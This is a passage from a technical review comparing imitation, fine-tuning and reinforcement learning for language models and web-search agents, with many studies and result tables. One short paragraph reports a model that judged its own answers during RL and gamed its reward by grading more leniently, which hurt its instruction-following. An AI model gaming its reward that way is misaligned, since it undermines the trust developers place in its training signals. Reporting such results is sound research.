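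Razin and colleagues attribute the usual weakness of implicit reward models to their sensitivity to exact wording. Raising the score of one answer may not raise the score of a paraphrase, and may even lower it. In tests with six language models, the implicit versions did worse when the answers were paraphrased or translated, but about as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. This is a different explanation for the accuracy gap in Swamy and colleagues' experiments. It does not refute their broader claim that judging is simpler than writing, since the Hamiltonian model is an extreme case of that. But RL would not have helped that model, because it produced no correct routes that could be rewarded.

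The advantage of a simple judge also depends on keeping it separate from the writer. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) had one model both write answers and judge them during RL. Without safeguards, training could raise the reward by making the judgements more lenient, and the model's score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 73.9% to 55.1%.

### What carries over to demonstrations

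The 10 to 12 points reported by Swamy and colleagues come from testing two ways of using comparisons, so they don't measure what RL adds to behaviour cloning. Swamy and colleagues also prove a related result about SPIN, a method that treats each demonstration as the preferred answer and one of the model's own answers as the rejected one. A simplified (linear) version of SPIN changes the model, on average, in exactly the same way as ordinary behaviour cloning. Lowering the probability of all the model's own answers regardless of quality is like RL in which every answer earns the same reward, and the effects cancel out because the probabilities must add up to one.

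A model's own answers are therefore useful for this purpose only if something separates the good ones from the bad. A reward model or a program that checks the final answer can do that.

The argument about simple judges could apply to demonstrations too. A developer could infer from the demonstrations a reward that explains people's behaviour, then train a model on that reward instead of copying the behaviour. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. It should work better than copying when the demonstrators' goal is simpler than their actions. For example, "find reliable sources that answer the question" is much shorter than a description of every search and click in a WebGPT session. But most systems for answering questions don't learn their rewards this way, so the theory supports them only indirectly.

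### Training on the model's own answers

Other researchers think on-policy data, meaning answers from the current version of the model, accounts for more of the benefit. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that already solve mathematics problems but write far more reasoning than they need. Their reward was 1 for a correct solution of at most 3,500 tokens and 0 for anything else. They started from GRPO and removed the KL penalty and the comparison between attempts at the same question. This left the BC loss on the model's own successful solutions.

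This was enough to cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average solution from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while accuracy across five mathematics tests went from 59.0% to 59.9%. An existing method that used GRPO with a similar reward reached 56.8% with 2,806 tokens.

The researchers then tested whether the solutions had to be fresh. On a 7-billion-parameter model, they ran a control version that used the same sampling and filtering but collected solutions in large batches, each covering as many questions as 50 steps of the main method. After seven batches, the model's solutions were only modestly shorter and much less accurate. Stale data may also help explain RL's lead in Chaudhry's number puzzles, where the fine-tuning used only solutions from the untrained model.

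Despite its name, on-policy supervised fine-tuning is a very simple form of RL, since the model writes its own answers and training reinforces the successful ones. Zhao and colleagues' results show that much of GRPO is unnecessary for this task, but not that copying someone else's demonstrations would work as well. The task was also easy for RL, because the models could already solve many of the problems and only had to favour their shorter solutions.

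In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied what models forget when they learn a new skill. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and tested it on unrelated tasks before and after. When RL improved the new skill, scores on the unrelated tasks hardly changed. When SFT reached similar scores on the new skill, scores on the unrelated tasks fell much more.

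There are two obvious differences between the methods that might explain this. RL uses the model's own answers, and it also learns from wrong ones. The researchers separated the two with four training methods on the chemistry questions:

| | Model's own answers | Answers from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from correct answers only | 1–0 Reinforce | SFT |
| Learns from correct and wrong answers | GRPO | SimPO |

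The two methods in the left column preserved old skills about equally well, and SimPO behaved much like SFT. So how well a method preserved old skills depended on where its answers came from, not on whether it learned from mistakes. 1–0 Reinforce uses essentially the same idea as Zhao and colleagues' method.

The source of the training answers might matter. Suppose a model answers a question in one correct way 30% of the time, in another correct way 10% of the time, and wrongly 60% of the time. Keeping only its correct answers gives a mix of 75% and 25%, which is 0.9 nats from the original model, the closest an always-correct policy can be. If the demonstrations all use the second way, a perfect copy of them is 2.3 nats away but no more accurate. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL with right-or-wrong rewards ends at the always-correct policy closest to the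 original model.

They found that the KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting well, accounting for 96% of the variation in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% with language models. (The best predictor was a version of KL that averages over the original model's answers, while the proof uses the version that averages over the trained model's. Both predicted well.)

Imitation can cause as little forgetting as RL if its examples are close to what the model would have done anyway. In the image experiment, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL when its labels were the correct ones closest to the original model's behaviour. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model did as well as RL. So RL's advantage was in finding suitable examples, which any method could then use.

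This does not contradict the data processing inequality, which limits what training can reveal about raters' preferences. A pretrained model has many abilities that the comparisons don't cover, and training on its own answers seems to disturb fewer of them. Zhao et al. and Shenfeld et al. also used rewards that checked each answer, so every new attempt produced new, reliable feedback. Their results are therefore better evidence about RL with checkable rewards than about RL with a fixed reward model.

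### Unfamiliar inputs and changed rules

Training can also be judged by how well a model performs on inputs unlike those it trained on. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this, compared SFT, RL and best-of-16 on versions of Llama 7B, with GPT-4 as the judge. The summarisation models trained on Reddit posts and were then tested on news articles. Best-of-16 did best on both, followed by RL and then SFT, but all three got worse by about the same amount on news, so RL was no more robust than SFT.

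On written instructions, however, RL beat best-of-16, and its advantage over SFT was larger on instructions with several steps, which were the furthest from the training data. When the instructions differed less from the training data, all three methods again lost about the same amount of performance.

RL also made the summaries less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and found that the RL model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the SFT model's, in both wording and meaning. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. Best-of-16 did not make summaries of different posts more alike, so the reward model alone cannot have caused that effect. A stronger KL penalty, which should have kept the model closer to the more varied SFT model, reduced variety further.

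Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, drew a much sharper contrast. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model, which handles text and images, on two tasks and then tested it under different rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative ones such as "left".

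| Test with changed rules | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

*Share of games solved, or of navigation steps that were correct.*

SFT made the model worse in every row and RL made it better. The same happened when the rules stayed fixed but the pictures changed. For example, after the model was trained on black cards, its success rate with red cards rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with RL and fell to 13.7% with SFT.

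However, the title overstates these results. RL's gains with the new card rules were only 3 to 3.5 points, and the model still failed to solve most games. The gain also depended on how many tries the model got during RL, when a checker told it what was wrong and let it try again. In the text version of the game, ten rounds of checking added 6 points with the new rules, while a single round added only half a point with the same amount of computation.

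RL also needed SFT. Every run that began without it failed, because the original model wrote long, rambling replies from which the checker could not extract an answer. But RL could not restore a model's performance under the new rules if the model had first trained on the demonstrations for too long.

When navigation collapsed to 1.3%, the model seems more likely to have kept using compass directions than to have forgotten how to navigate. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) supports this kind of explanation, attributing much of SFT's apparent failure to training on a single fixed set of instructions, which a model can ignore and still answer correctly in training. Varying the instructions during training fixed much of the problem. Demonstrations with written-out reasoning also helped models with harder problems, such as card games with five cards instead of four. With both changes,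 SFT matched or beat RL on the paper's tests.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks for an explanation in the data, and proposes filtering the demonstrations to close the gap for models that handle images. Hou and colleagues' experiments with larger sets of solutions also suggest that the data matters. RL may generalise better than SFT with the demonstrations that developers usually have, but the difference is not inherent in the two methods. However, the best source of better demonstrations may be a model trained with RL.

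### Choosing a strategy or improving it

If RL mostly reinforces what a model can already do, the demonstrations should limit what it can achieve. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested this in *Select and Improve* with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, which wrap around like the hours on a clock. Each number has an arbitrary name, such as "e7", so that the model cannot rely on the mathematics it learned in pretraining.

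In some problems, the task is to find the result of applying a list of operations to a starting number. In others, it is to find the starting number from the operations and the result. A forward strategy applies the operations in order, which suits the first type, and a backward strategy undoes them from the end, which suits the second. Either strategy can solve both types, but the one less suited to a problem requires awkward algebra and leads to many mistakes.

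The researchers fine-tuned three models on problems with two to five operations, using forward solutions, backward solutions or a random mix of the two. They then applied RL with a reward for correct final answers. This is how the models did on problems with six to nine operations:

| Strategies in the demonstrations | After SFT | After RL on easy problems (2–5 operations) | After RL on hard problems (6–9 operations) |
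|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

After SFT, the model with both strategies picked one more or less at random. Within about 40 steps of RL on the hard problems, it learned to match each type of problem with the right strategy, which accounted for most of its improvement. The other two models each had only one strategy. RL raised the backward-only model from 38.9% to 96.0% on the problems that suit its strategy but left it at about 12% on the rest.

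That rise to 96.0% shows that RL can also improve an existing strategy, but it did so only when the problems were harder than those in the demonstrations. RL on easy problems made both single-strategy models slightly worse. It helped the model that had both strategies, mainly by improving its choice between them.

RL added so much partly because the researchers assigned strategies to the demonstrations at random. The demonstrations therefore didn't show which strategy suited which type of problem, and the model could learn this only from the reward. If the demonstrations had always used the suitable strategy, BC alone would probably have learned the match. Human demonstrations are likely to fall between these two cases, since people often choose a sensible approach but not always the best one.

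None of the models developed a new strategy during RL. In a further experiment, each problem was a chain of several parts, where the answer to one part was needed for the next. RL taught models to solve chains of three to five parts if the demonstrations had included chains of two. Without any such demonstrations, RL did not improve the models' performance, even though they could already solve each part separately.

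Earlier work had found that RL can teach models to combine separate skills, so this limit may depend on the task. The runs were also short, at most 1,000 steps, and used a small model. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that longer training on hard problems appears to produce new abilities in other studies, and they think that how it does so is perhaps the most important open question from their work.

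## Search agents rewarded for checkable answers

WebGPT learned from human demonstrations and human comparisons. Most developers of search agents now use neither. Instead, they get demonstrations from a stronger language model and often base the RL reward only on whether the final answer matches a known correct one.

RL that rewards checkable answers uses no model of human preference, so its results can't show how much WebGPT's comparisons contributed or whether readers would like the answers better. They can show whether a search agent needs demonstrations before RL, how well it does with imitation alone, and how much RL then adds. They can also help explain why RL improved WebGPT less than half as much as best-of-64 did. Errors in the reward model or a poor training run could have caused this. If RL also gains little when the reward is nearly always right, reward model errors are not the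 whole explanation.

### Questions with known answers

A checkable reward needs questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. *Bathys* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question that asks when a film came out and describes three of its cast members by their other roles: the title role in *Locke*, Churchill in *Darkest Hour* and Charlie Croker in the 1969 version of *The Italian Job*. The actors are Tom Hardy, Gary Oldman and Michael Caine. Any two of them have appeared together in several films from different years, but only *The Dark Knight Rises* has all three, so the answer is 2012.

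Software builds such questions backwards. It starts from the film, finds people connected with it, and replaces their names with indirect descriptions. Two agents with web access then test the question. One attempts it repeatedly to estimate its difficulty, and the second looks for other answers that fit.

Some questions are still faulty. When Chen and colleagues reviewed BrowseComp, the test of hard-to-find facts, they found several misspelled reference answers and one question about an actor that fitted both Rishi Kapoor and Matthew Modine. Because correct answers can differ in spelling or wording, many developers use a language model to decide whether an answer matches the reference. This is much easier than predicting preferences, because the model is given the correct answer. Long reports have no single answer to match, so developers must grade them in other ways.

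Developers also use the same questions to produce demonstrations. A teacher model attempts each question with real search tools, and developers usually discard the records that end in a wrong answer. For *DeepResearch-9K*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) had the 30-billion-parameter agent Tongyi DeepResearch attempt 9,000 questions and kept the 5,026 records in which it was right. Building the dataset took about $200 in search fees and about 8,000 hours of GPU time. People had spent more than 5,000 hours producing WebGPT's demonstrations and comparisons.

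Discarding wrong answers also makes imitation less distinct from RL. The filter uses the answer key, so a model trained to imitate the remaining records already gets some of the information that the reward would supply in RL.

### A recipe from SFT to GRPO

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a typical recipe in detail in *PrimeSeeker*. They started from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a 30-billion-parameter model that its developers had already trained to reason at length. Their questions describe things without naming them. In one, the agent must identify a play from a description before it can look up a related ceremony and, finally, a place. They dropped any question that the teacher could answer without searching.

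While building each question, Peng and colleagues recorded the facts that a successful search should establish. As the teacher browsed, software used these facts to highlight relevant passages on pages the teacher had already opened, except passages that gave away the answer. They removed the highlights before training, so the student model copied searches guided by hints that it did not see.

The SFT data consisted of 9,221 of these demonstrations and 902 Chinese ones from another project, with 534 of the total set aside for validation. The loss covered the teacher's reasoning, tool calls and answers, but not the text of the web pages, which the model only reads.

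RL then ran for 64 steps. In each, the model made four attempts at each of 16 questions, which adds up to 4,096 attempts at no more than 1,024 questions. The algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which scores each attempt against its group, meaning all the attempts at the same question:

Advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Peng and colleagues tried two rewards. The simpler one depends only on whether the answer is right. The other adds 0.1 for each listed intermediate fact that the attempt established and, if the answer is right, 0.2 for each fact that directly confirms it. The total bonus is capped at 0.5. In the invented attempts below, a right answer earns 1.

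| Attempt | Answer | Facts established | Reward, answer only | Advantage | Reward with facts | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 3 intermediate, 1 confirming | 1 | +1.73 | 1.5 | +1.70 |
| B | Wrong | 3 intermediate | 0 | −0.58 | 0.3 | −0.29 |
| C | Wrong | 1 intermediate | 0 | −0.58 | 0.1 | −0.62 |
| D | Wrong | None | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.79 |

Training raises the probability of everything the model wrote in attempt A and lowers the probability of what it wrote in the other attempts. These changes are in proportion to the advantages, with the same kind of cap as in PPO. Under the simpler reward, attempt B scores no higher than D, even though B found most of the evidence.

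The difference is larger when every attempt fails. If A had also been wrong and established no facts, the simpler reward would be zero for all four attempts, and the model would learn nothing from the group. With credit for facts, the rewards would be 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and the advantages would be −0.82, +1.63, 0 and −0.82. Attempt B would be reinforced almost as strongly as a correct answer, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences.

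Groups without a signal are common when a model is weak. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, all four attempts in a group fail 81% of the time. With a 34% chance, only about a fifth of groups are all wrong or all right. This is one reason to train on demonstrations first.

The results depended heavily on the reward:

| Test | After SFT | After RL, answer only | After RL with facts |
|---|---|---|---|
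| BrowseComp | 34.3 | 32.8 | 39.2 |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 40.8 | 47.5 | 42.3 |
| xbench-DeepSearch, May 2025 | 71.6 | 74.0 | 76.0 |
| xbench-DeepSearch, October 2025 | 40.3 | 35.8 | 41.0 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 58.3 | 56.3 | 62.1 |
| Average | 49.1 | 49.3 | 52.1 |

*Percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over three attempts.*

With the simpler reward, RL gained almost nothing on average and narrowed the range of questions the model could answer. Averaged over the five tests, the share of questions the model got right at least once in three attempts fell from 67.6% to 64.8%. The richer reward, which gives credit for facts, raised it to 70.7%. Both BrowseComp tests used only 200 questions, so the differences on individual tests are uncertain. The small gains with the richer reward are more convincing because they appear on all five tests.

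A reward that was nearly always right was therefore not enough here. The richer reward worked better partly because it also gave the model information about which facts mattered on the way to the answer. So the average gain of 3.1 points measures the combined effect of RL and that information.

Even the richer reward applies to an attempt as a whole. *KnowGPO* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained with GRPO that found the correct answer, searched for four more turns and replaced it with a wrong one. If that had happened in training, GRPO would have made the good searches less likely along with the bad final decision. KnowGPO instead compares individual searches from attempts that had established the same facts up to that point, and rewards each search for the new facts it found.

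### RL without demonstrations

Search-R1 (Jin and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with RL without first having it imitate demonstrations. The model puts a query between two markers, receives three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and can then search again or answer. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly and 0 if it doesn't. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the system in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* and measured average accuracy over seven sets of factual questions at 40.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.9% for the 3B version.

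These scores show that RL can produce a working search agent without demonstrations, but the experiments included no model trained by imitation for comparison. Xu and colleagues raised the averages to 44.2% and 33.1%, still without demonstrations, by changing the prompt, the reward and the algorithm. Dropping the instruction to reason before every search alone raised the 7B model's score to 42.2%.

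Many developers use a reward called F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference is "Gary Oldman", the answer "Oldman" scores 0.67 instead of the 0 it would get under exact matching. In these runs, however, training with F1 tended to collapse because the model stopped answering. A missing answer scored zero, the same as a wrong one, so the reward did not favor trying. Subtracting 0.1 for never searching and another 0.1 for giving no answer fixed this, and raised the F1 result from 39.1% to 42.9%, slightly above the 42.2% for exact matching.

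GRPO was the least stable of the three algorithms compared, though its final score of 43.3% was close to the best. REINFORCE, an older and simpler method, scored 43.7% and averaged 1.35 searches per question, while PPO averaged 1.97.

Wu and colleagues compared RL with and without demonstrations on harder questions. They used two 3-billion-parameter models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and a DeepSeek model provided the reward by judging their attempts. Qwen-2.5-3B scored about 12% after RL alone, but more than 20% when it was first trained on the 5,026 demonstrations. Llama-3.2-3B did best without demonstrations, reaching 22.5% with PPO alone, the highest score in the study.

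Llama's lead is small, since the better models all finished near 20%, and the study did not test SFT alone. The test was also unusual because the teacher had got all 1,774 questions wrong, so copying the teacher was perhaps less useful than on an ordinary test. RL could train on 2,200 other questions that the teacher had failed, because it needs only the correct answer to a question, not a demonstration of how to find it.

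Skipping demonstrations failed in *ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents learn several skills in turn. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base to search with RL alone, it produced fewer valid commands than before, and more of its output ran past the length limit. When they used SFT to teach it the format and then applied RL, it answered 49.9% of Natural Questions correctly, up from 13.3% before either stage.

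Only part of that rise came from learning to search. Training the base model with RL to follow written instructions, with no search practice, raised its score on the same questions to 26.4%. Much of its initial difficulty may therefore have been with producing an answer in the right form.

The command format may also explain why RL alone worked in Search-R1 but not in ACLArena. In Search-R1, the model only has to put its query between two markers. In ACLArena, the model has to write a structured record with the tool's name and arguments, which is easier to get wrong.

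The length of the search matters too. If one faulty command ends the session, a model that gets 80% of its commands right would complete 64% of sessions that need two commands, but only one in 70,000 sessions that need fifty. Search-R1's questions usually take one or two searches, while the larger Bathys model averaged 51 rounds per BrowseComp question after SFT.

### Demonstrations without online RL

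Online RL on the live web is slow and expensive. In *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 50 steps of GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter model cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. The researchers therefore trained their main model entirely on data collected in advance. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 demonstrations from proprietary models, then trained it with DPO on 21,000 pairs of attempts.

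| Test | After SFT | After DPO | WebExplorer-8B, with online RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA (navigating websites) | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

SFT accounted for most of the finished model's performance, and DPO added 2.2 points on average. In the DPO stage, the SFT model wrote the attempts and another language model scored them to decide which were better, so this stage was not imitation. It was similar to the online DPO that Swamy and colleagues tested, which is a mild form of RL.

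OffSeeker beats WebExplorer on three tests and loses on three, including both versions of BrowseComp, which require especially demanding searches. The two systems were trained on different data, so their scores can't isolate the effect of online RL. They do show that an 8B model trained without online RL can score close to one of the same size trained with it. Zhou and colleagues put their search costs during training at zero, but this overstates the saving, because the teacher and the SFT model both had to search the web to produce the training data.

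Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) needed far fewer demonstrations in *Harness-Search*. Their system divides a search among three roles: one proposes what to do next, one manages the saved evidence, and one decides whether the evidence is sufficient. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 1,132 examples from sessions in which GPT-5.5 played these roles, all on questions about US company filings. On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, the share of relevant documents in the final evidence rose from 57.8% to 65.1%. It also rose by 1.2 to 13.2 points on the other three tests, so the benefit extended beyond company filings.

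These scores measure evidence found rather than questions answered. The fine-tuned system also beat Harness-1, a rival trained with both SFT and RL, but this is weak evidence about the effect of RL, because Harness-Search already had more than twice the recall of Harness-1 on BrowseComp-Plus before fine-tuning. Most of its lead therefore came from how it organises a search.

ACLArena contains a closer test of imitation. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on successful sessions from four specialist models, each trained with RL. On Natural Questions, which requires short searches, the copy scored 48.2% with SFT alone, close to the search specialist's 49.9%. It fell much further behind on more complicated customer-service tasks for an online shop, which involve up to fifteen tools. It scored 5.9% on these, or 10.1% with a more balanced mix of examples, while the specialist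 for those tasks scored 33.2%.

### Gains from RL after SFT

Studies that score the same model before and after RL give the most direct evidence of what RL adds. In KnowGPO, Chen and colleagues trained an 8B model using ordinary GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward, and its scores rose by 2.8 to 7 points across all four tests. Their own method, which gives credit for individual searches, raised the same starting model's scores by 7 to 9 points.

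Zhou and colleagues list scores before and after RL for two other systems. RL raised the 30B model WebSailor-V2 from 24.4 to 35.3 on BrowseComp and from 28.3 to 44.1 on the Chinese version. The 9B model DeepDive barely changed, going from 5.6 to 6.3 on BrowseComp and from 15.7 to 15.1 on the Chinese version.

Bathys had an extra step between SFT and RL called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which trains the model on whole sessions labelled good or bad, without needing to pair them. Chen and colleagues used 10,672 sessions, half good and half bad. Some came from earlier RL runs, so the model learned from RL data before its own RL began. On 200 BrowseComp questions, the 27-billion-parameter version scored 65.0% after SFT, 66.5% after KTO and 75.5% after RL.

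RL did not help until the researchers changed how it handled long sessions. They started from GSPO, a variant of GRPO that applies its cap to a whole attempt instead of to each token.

| Training of the 27B model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | Seal-0 (conflicting sources) | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and KTO | 66.5 | 75.8 | 49.5 | 62.0 |
| Then ordinary GSPO | 66.0 | 65.7 | 43.2 | 52.0 |
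| Then GSPO with compressed histories | 64.0 | 59.9 | 42.3 | 51.0 |
| Then the corrected version | 75.5 | 72.0 | 62.2 | 70.0 |

When a search grows too long for the model to read at once, the system compresses the history, which splits the attempt into pieces for training. Suppose the pieces have 1,000 and 9,000 tokens. If training averages over each piece separately, the attempt counts twice as much as one that was never split, and a token in the short piece counts nine times as much as a token in the long one. The corrected version gives the pieces weights of 0.1 and 0.9, so every token in the attempt counts equally. It also makes other changes to how training compares old and new probabilities, which Chen and colleagues did not test separately.

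Much of the improvement on BrowseComp came from finishing more searches. The model completed 84.5% of its sessions after SFT and 94.0% after RL. If unfinished sessions count as wrong, 77% of the finished ones were right after SFT. At that rate, completing 94% would have raised the score from 65% to about 72%, roughly two thirds of the total gain. Demonstrations cannot easily teach a model to stop in time if they include only searches that the teacher finished successfully, but RL gives the model low rewards when its own searches run out of time.

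KTO had the opposite effect. The share of sessions the model finished fell to 73.5%, but about 90% of those were now right. RL then got the model to answer many of the questions it had been leaving unfinished, though a somewhat smaller share of its answers were right. The gain did not extend to BrowseComp-ZH, where the score fell by nearly four points.

### Why the results differ

| System | Starting model | Demonstrations | RL questions | Test | Untrained | After SFT | After further training |
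|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, reproduced | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | Two public training sets | Seven question sets | – | – | 40.3 (RL) |
| DeepResearch-9K | Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 7,226 | Questions the teacher failed | – | – | 22.5 (RL) |
| DeepResearch-9K | Qwen-2.5-3B | 0 | 7,226 | Same | – | – | about 12 (RL) |
| DeepResearch-9K | Qwen-2.5-3B | 5,026 | 7,226 | Same | – | – | over 20 (RL) |
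| ACLArena | Qwen3-8B-Base | – | – | Natural Questions | 13.3 | – | 49.9 (RL) |
| OffSeeker | Qwen3-8B | 33,000 | 0 | BrowseComp-ZH | – | 24.2 | 26.6 (DPO) |
| Harness-Search | GPT-OSS-20B | 1,132 | 0 | BrowseComp-Plus, evidence found | 57.8 | 65.1 | – |
| PrimeSeeker | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 9,589 | up to 1,024 | BrowseComp, 200 questions | – | 34.3 | 39.2 (RL with facts) |
| Bathys | Qwen3.6-27B | – | – | BrowseComp, 200 questions | – | 65.0 | 66.5 (KTO), 75.5 (RL) |

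*Scores are percentages. A dash means there is no separate figure.*

Differences between the starting models explain some of the disagreement. RL works only if the model succeeds often enough, which depends on what it learned earlier and how complicated the tools are. Size isn't decisive, since RL worked without demonstrations for a 3B Llama but not for an 8B Qwen, though on different tasks. In DeepResearch-9K, even two models of the same size responded differently with the same questions and tools.

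The teacher also matters. Imitation did best relative to RL in ACLArena's search task, where the teacher had already been trained with RL on the same task. Tongyi DeepResearch, the teacher for DeepResearch-9K, had also gone through online RL. A student that imitates such a teacher gains some of the benefit of the teacher's RL, and this benefit is credited to imitation when the student is compared before and after its own RL.

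A third influence is how much room for improvement SFT leaves. RL had a lot to improve in Bathys, where about one search in six ran out of time. DeepDive may have solved too few hard questions for RL to learn much from its successes. If it solved its training questions as rarely as it solved BrowseComp questions, about four in five groups of four attempts would have contained no success. With so few systems, and so many differences between them, this explanation is a guess. These studies also lack a data-matched control like the one Pan and colleagues used, so part of each gain may come from training on additional questions.

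Nearly all of this evidence comes from models whose weights are public. Some large companies publish scores by training stage for such models, including Alibaba for WebSailor-V2 and Tencent for OffSeeker. There is much less evidence for the leading commercial systems. The main results for Bathys include GPT-5.5 and two Claude models, but only their final scores, which cannot be divided between imitation and RL. In ACLArena, Wang and colleagues criticize recent technical reports on agents more generally for giving few details of training and rarely comparing alternatives under controlled conditions.

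## Long research answers graded against rubrics

Rewards for short, checkable answers do not reliably teach a model to write reports. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) tested several search agents on four sets of questions that require long research answers. The 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 averaged 14.9 out of 100, and the larger Tongyi DeepResearch averaged 50.0.

Tests of long research answers are the closest present-day counterpart of WebGPT's task. The model searches the web and writes a long answer with citations, and the reward has to come from a judgement of quality. Many newer projects have a language model check the answer against each criterion in a rubric written for that question, instead of using a reward model trained on human comparisons.

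### How criteria become a reward

In DR Tulu, the grader gives each criterion 1 if the answer meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. Each criterion also has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault:

Rubric score = Σ (weight × grade) / sum of the positive weights

One question in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is whether artificial turf with recycled plastic microbeads can cause permanent lung damage. Here are three invented criteria for grading answers to that question, with grades for two imaginary reports.

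| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that long-term studies are lacking | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gives the size of particles that can reach deep into the lungs | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Treats results from cells in a dish as proof of harm in people | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875 | (1.5 + 1 − 2) / 4 = 0.125 |

Small changes to the grading can matter. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from the AI company StepFun, describes an all-or-nothing version, in which a partly met requirement counts as unmet and a partly present fault counts as fully present. Under this version, report A would score 0.75 and report B −0.25. StepFun chose it because its graders disagreed most, with one another and with human experts, about what counted as "partially satisfied".

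A rubric lists what it rewards, unlike a reward model trained on comparisons, and a grader can check whether a report mentions particle size without knowing anyone's tastes. But a rubric gives no credit for good qualities that its criteria leave out. Human preferences also affect the reward only if people write the criteria or influence them in some other way. A longer report can still score higher, since it has more chances to meet each criterion.

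### DR Tulu

DR Tulu, which first appeared in November 2025, started from Qwen3-8B with tools for searching the web, reading pages and searching scientific papers. The SFT stage used about 16,000 demonstrations, roughly 10,000 with long answers and 6,000 with short ones. GPT-5 produced most of them, and the researchers adapted another 1,000 from Ai2 ScholarQA, a system that summarises scientific literature. They discarded GPT-5's sessions if the format was wrong or a short answer didn't match the known one.

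RL then trained the model on about 9,000 other questions, all calling for long answers. The model answered each question eight times, and GRPO compared the scores. Some of the questions came with rubrics. For the rest, a language model wrote the first criteria after reading search results on the question. Of the criteria written this way, 56% stated a particular fact that the answer should contain, compared with 22% of those written without search results.

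The rubrics also changed during training. At each step, another language model read the eight attempts and the sources retrieved for them, then wrote new criteria to separate the better attempts from the worse. The software dropped any new criterion on which all eight attempts scored the same, because it would give GRPO no training signal, and kept at most five of the rest, choosing those whose scores varied most. In a trial with a single question, which asked for a survey of a research field, some attempts contained irrelevant Python code. Few people would think to forbid this in advance, but the new criteria penalised it and it became rarer.

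| Test | Subject | Untrained | After SFT | After RL | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | Scientific literature | 57.2 | 72.3 | 88.3 | +16.0 |
| HealthBench | Health | 5.9 | 38.1 | 52.8 | +14.7 |
| ResearchQA | Academic research | 46.3 | 68.5 | 75.7 | +7.2 |
| DeepResearch Bench | General | 18.2 | 39.0 | 45.4 | +6.4 |
| Average | | 31.9 | 54.5 | 65.6 | +11.1 |

(The paper gives the SFT average as 53.9, but the four scores average 54.5.)

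SFT therefore accounted for about two thirds of the improvement and RL for one third. RL took far more compute, about 27,000 GPU-hours over 70 days, compared with 136 GPU-hours for SFT.

More demonstrations of the same kind would probably not have produced the gains that RL did. Scores on long answers rose substantially with only 5% of the demonstrations and largely levelled off beyond half of them, although scores on short questions that need several searches kept improving. This comparison is less strict than Pan and colleagues' test with matched tasks, but it supports the same conclusion.

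Demonstrations still helped. RL applied directly to Qwen3-8B improved it a great deal, but not as much as training on 5% of the demonstrations and then applying RL. Shao and colleagues also tried an extra round of fine-tuning on the SFT model's own best answers. This slightly improved the SFT model, but after RL it did worse than a model trained without the extra round. In the earlier experiments on choosing a starting model, the better imitator was also not the better starting point for RL.

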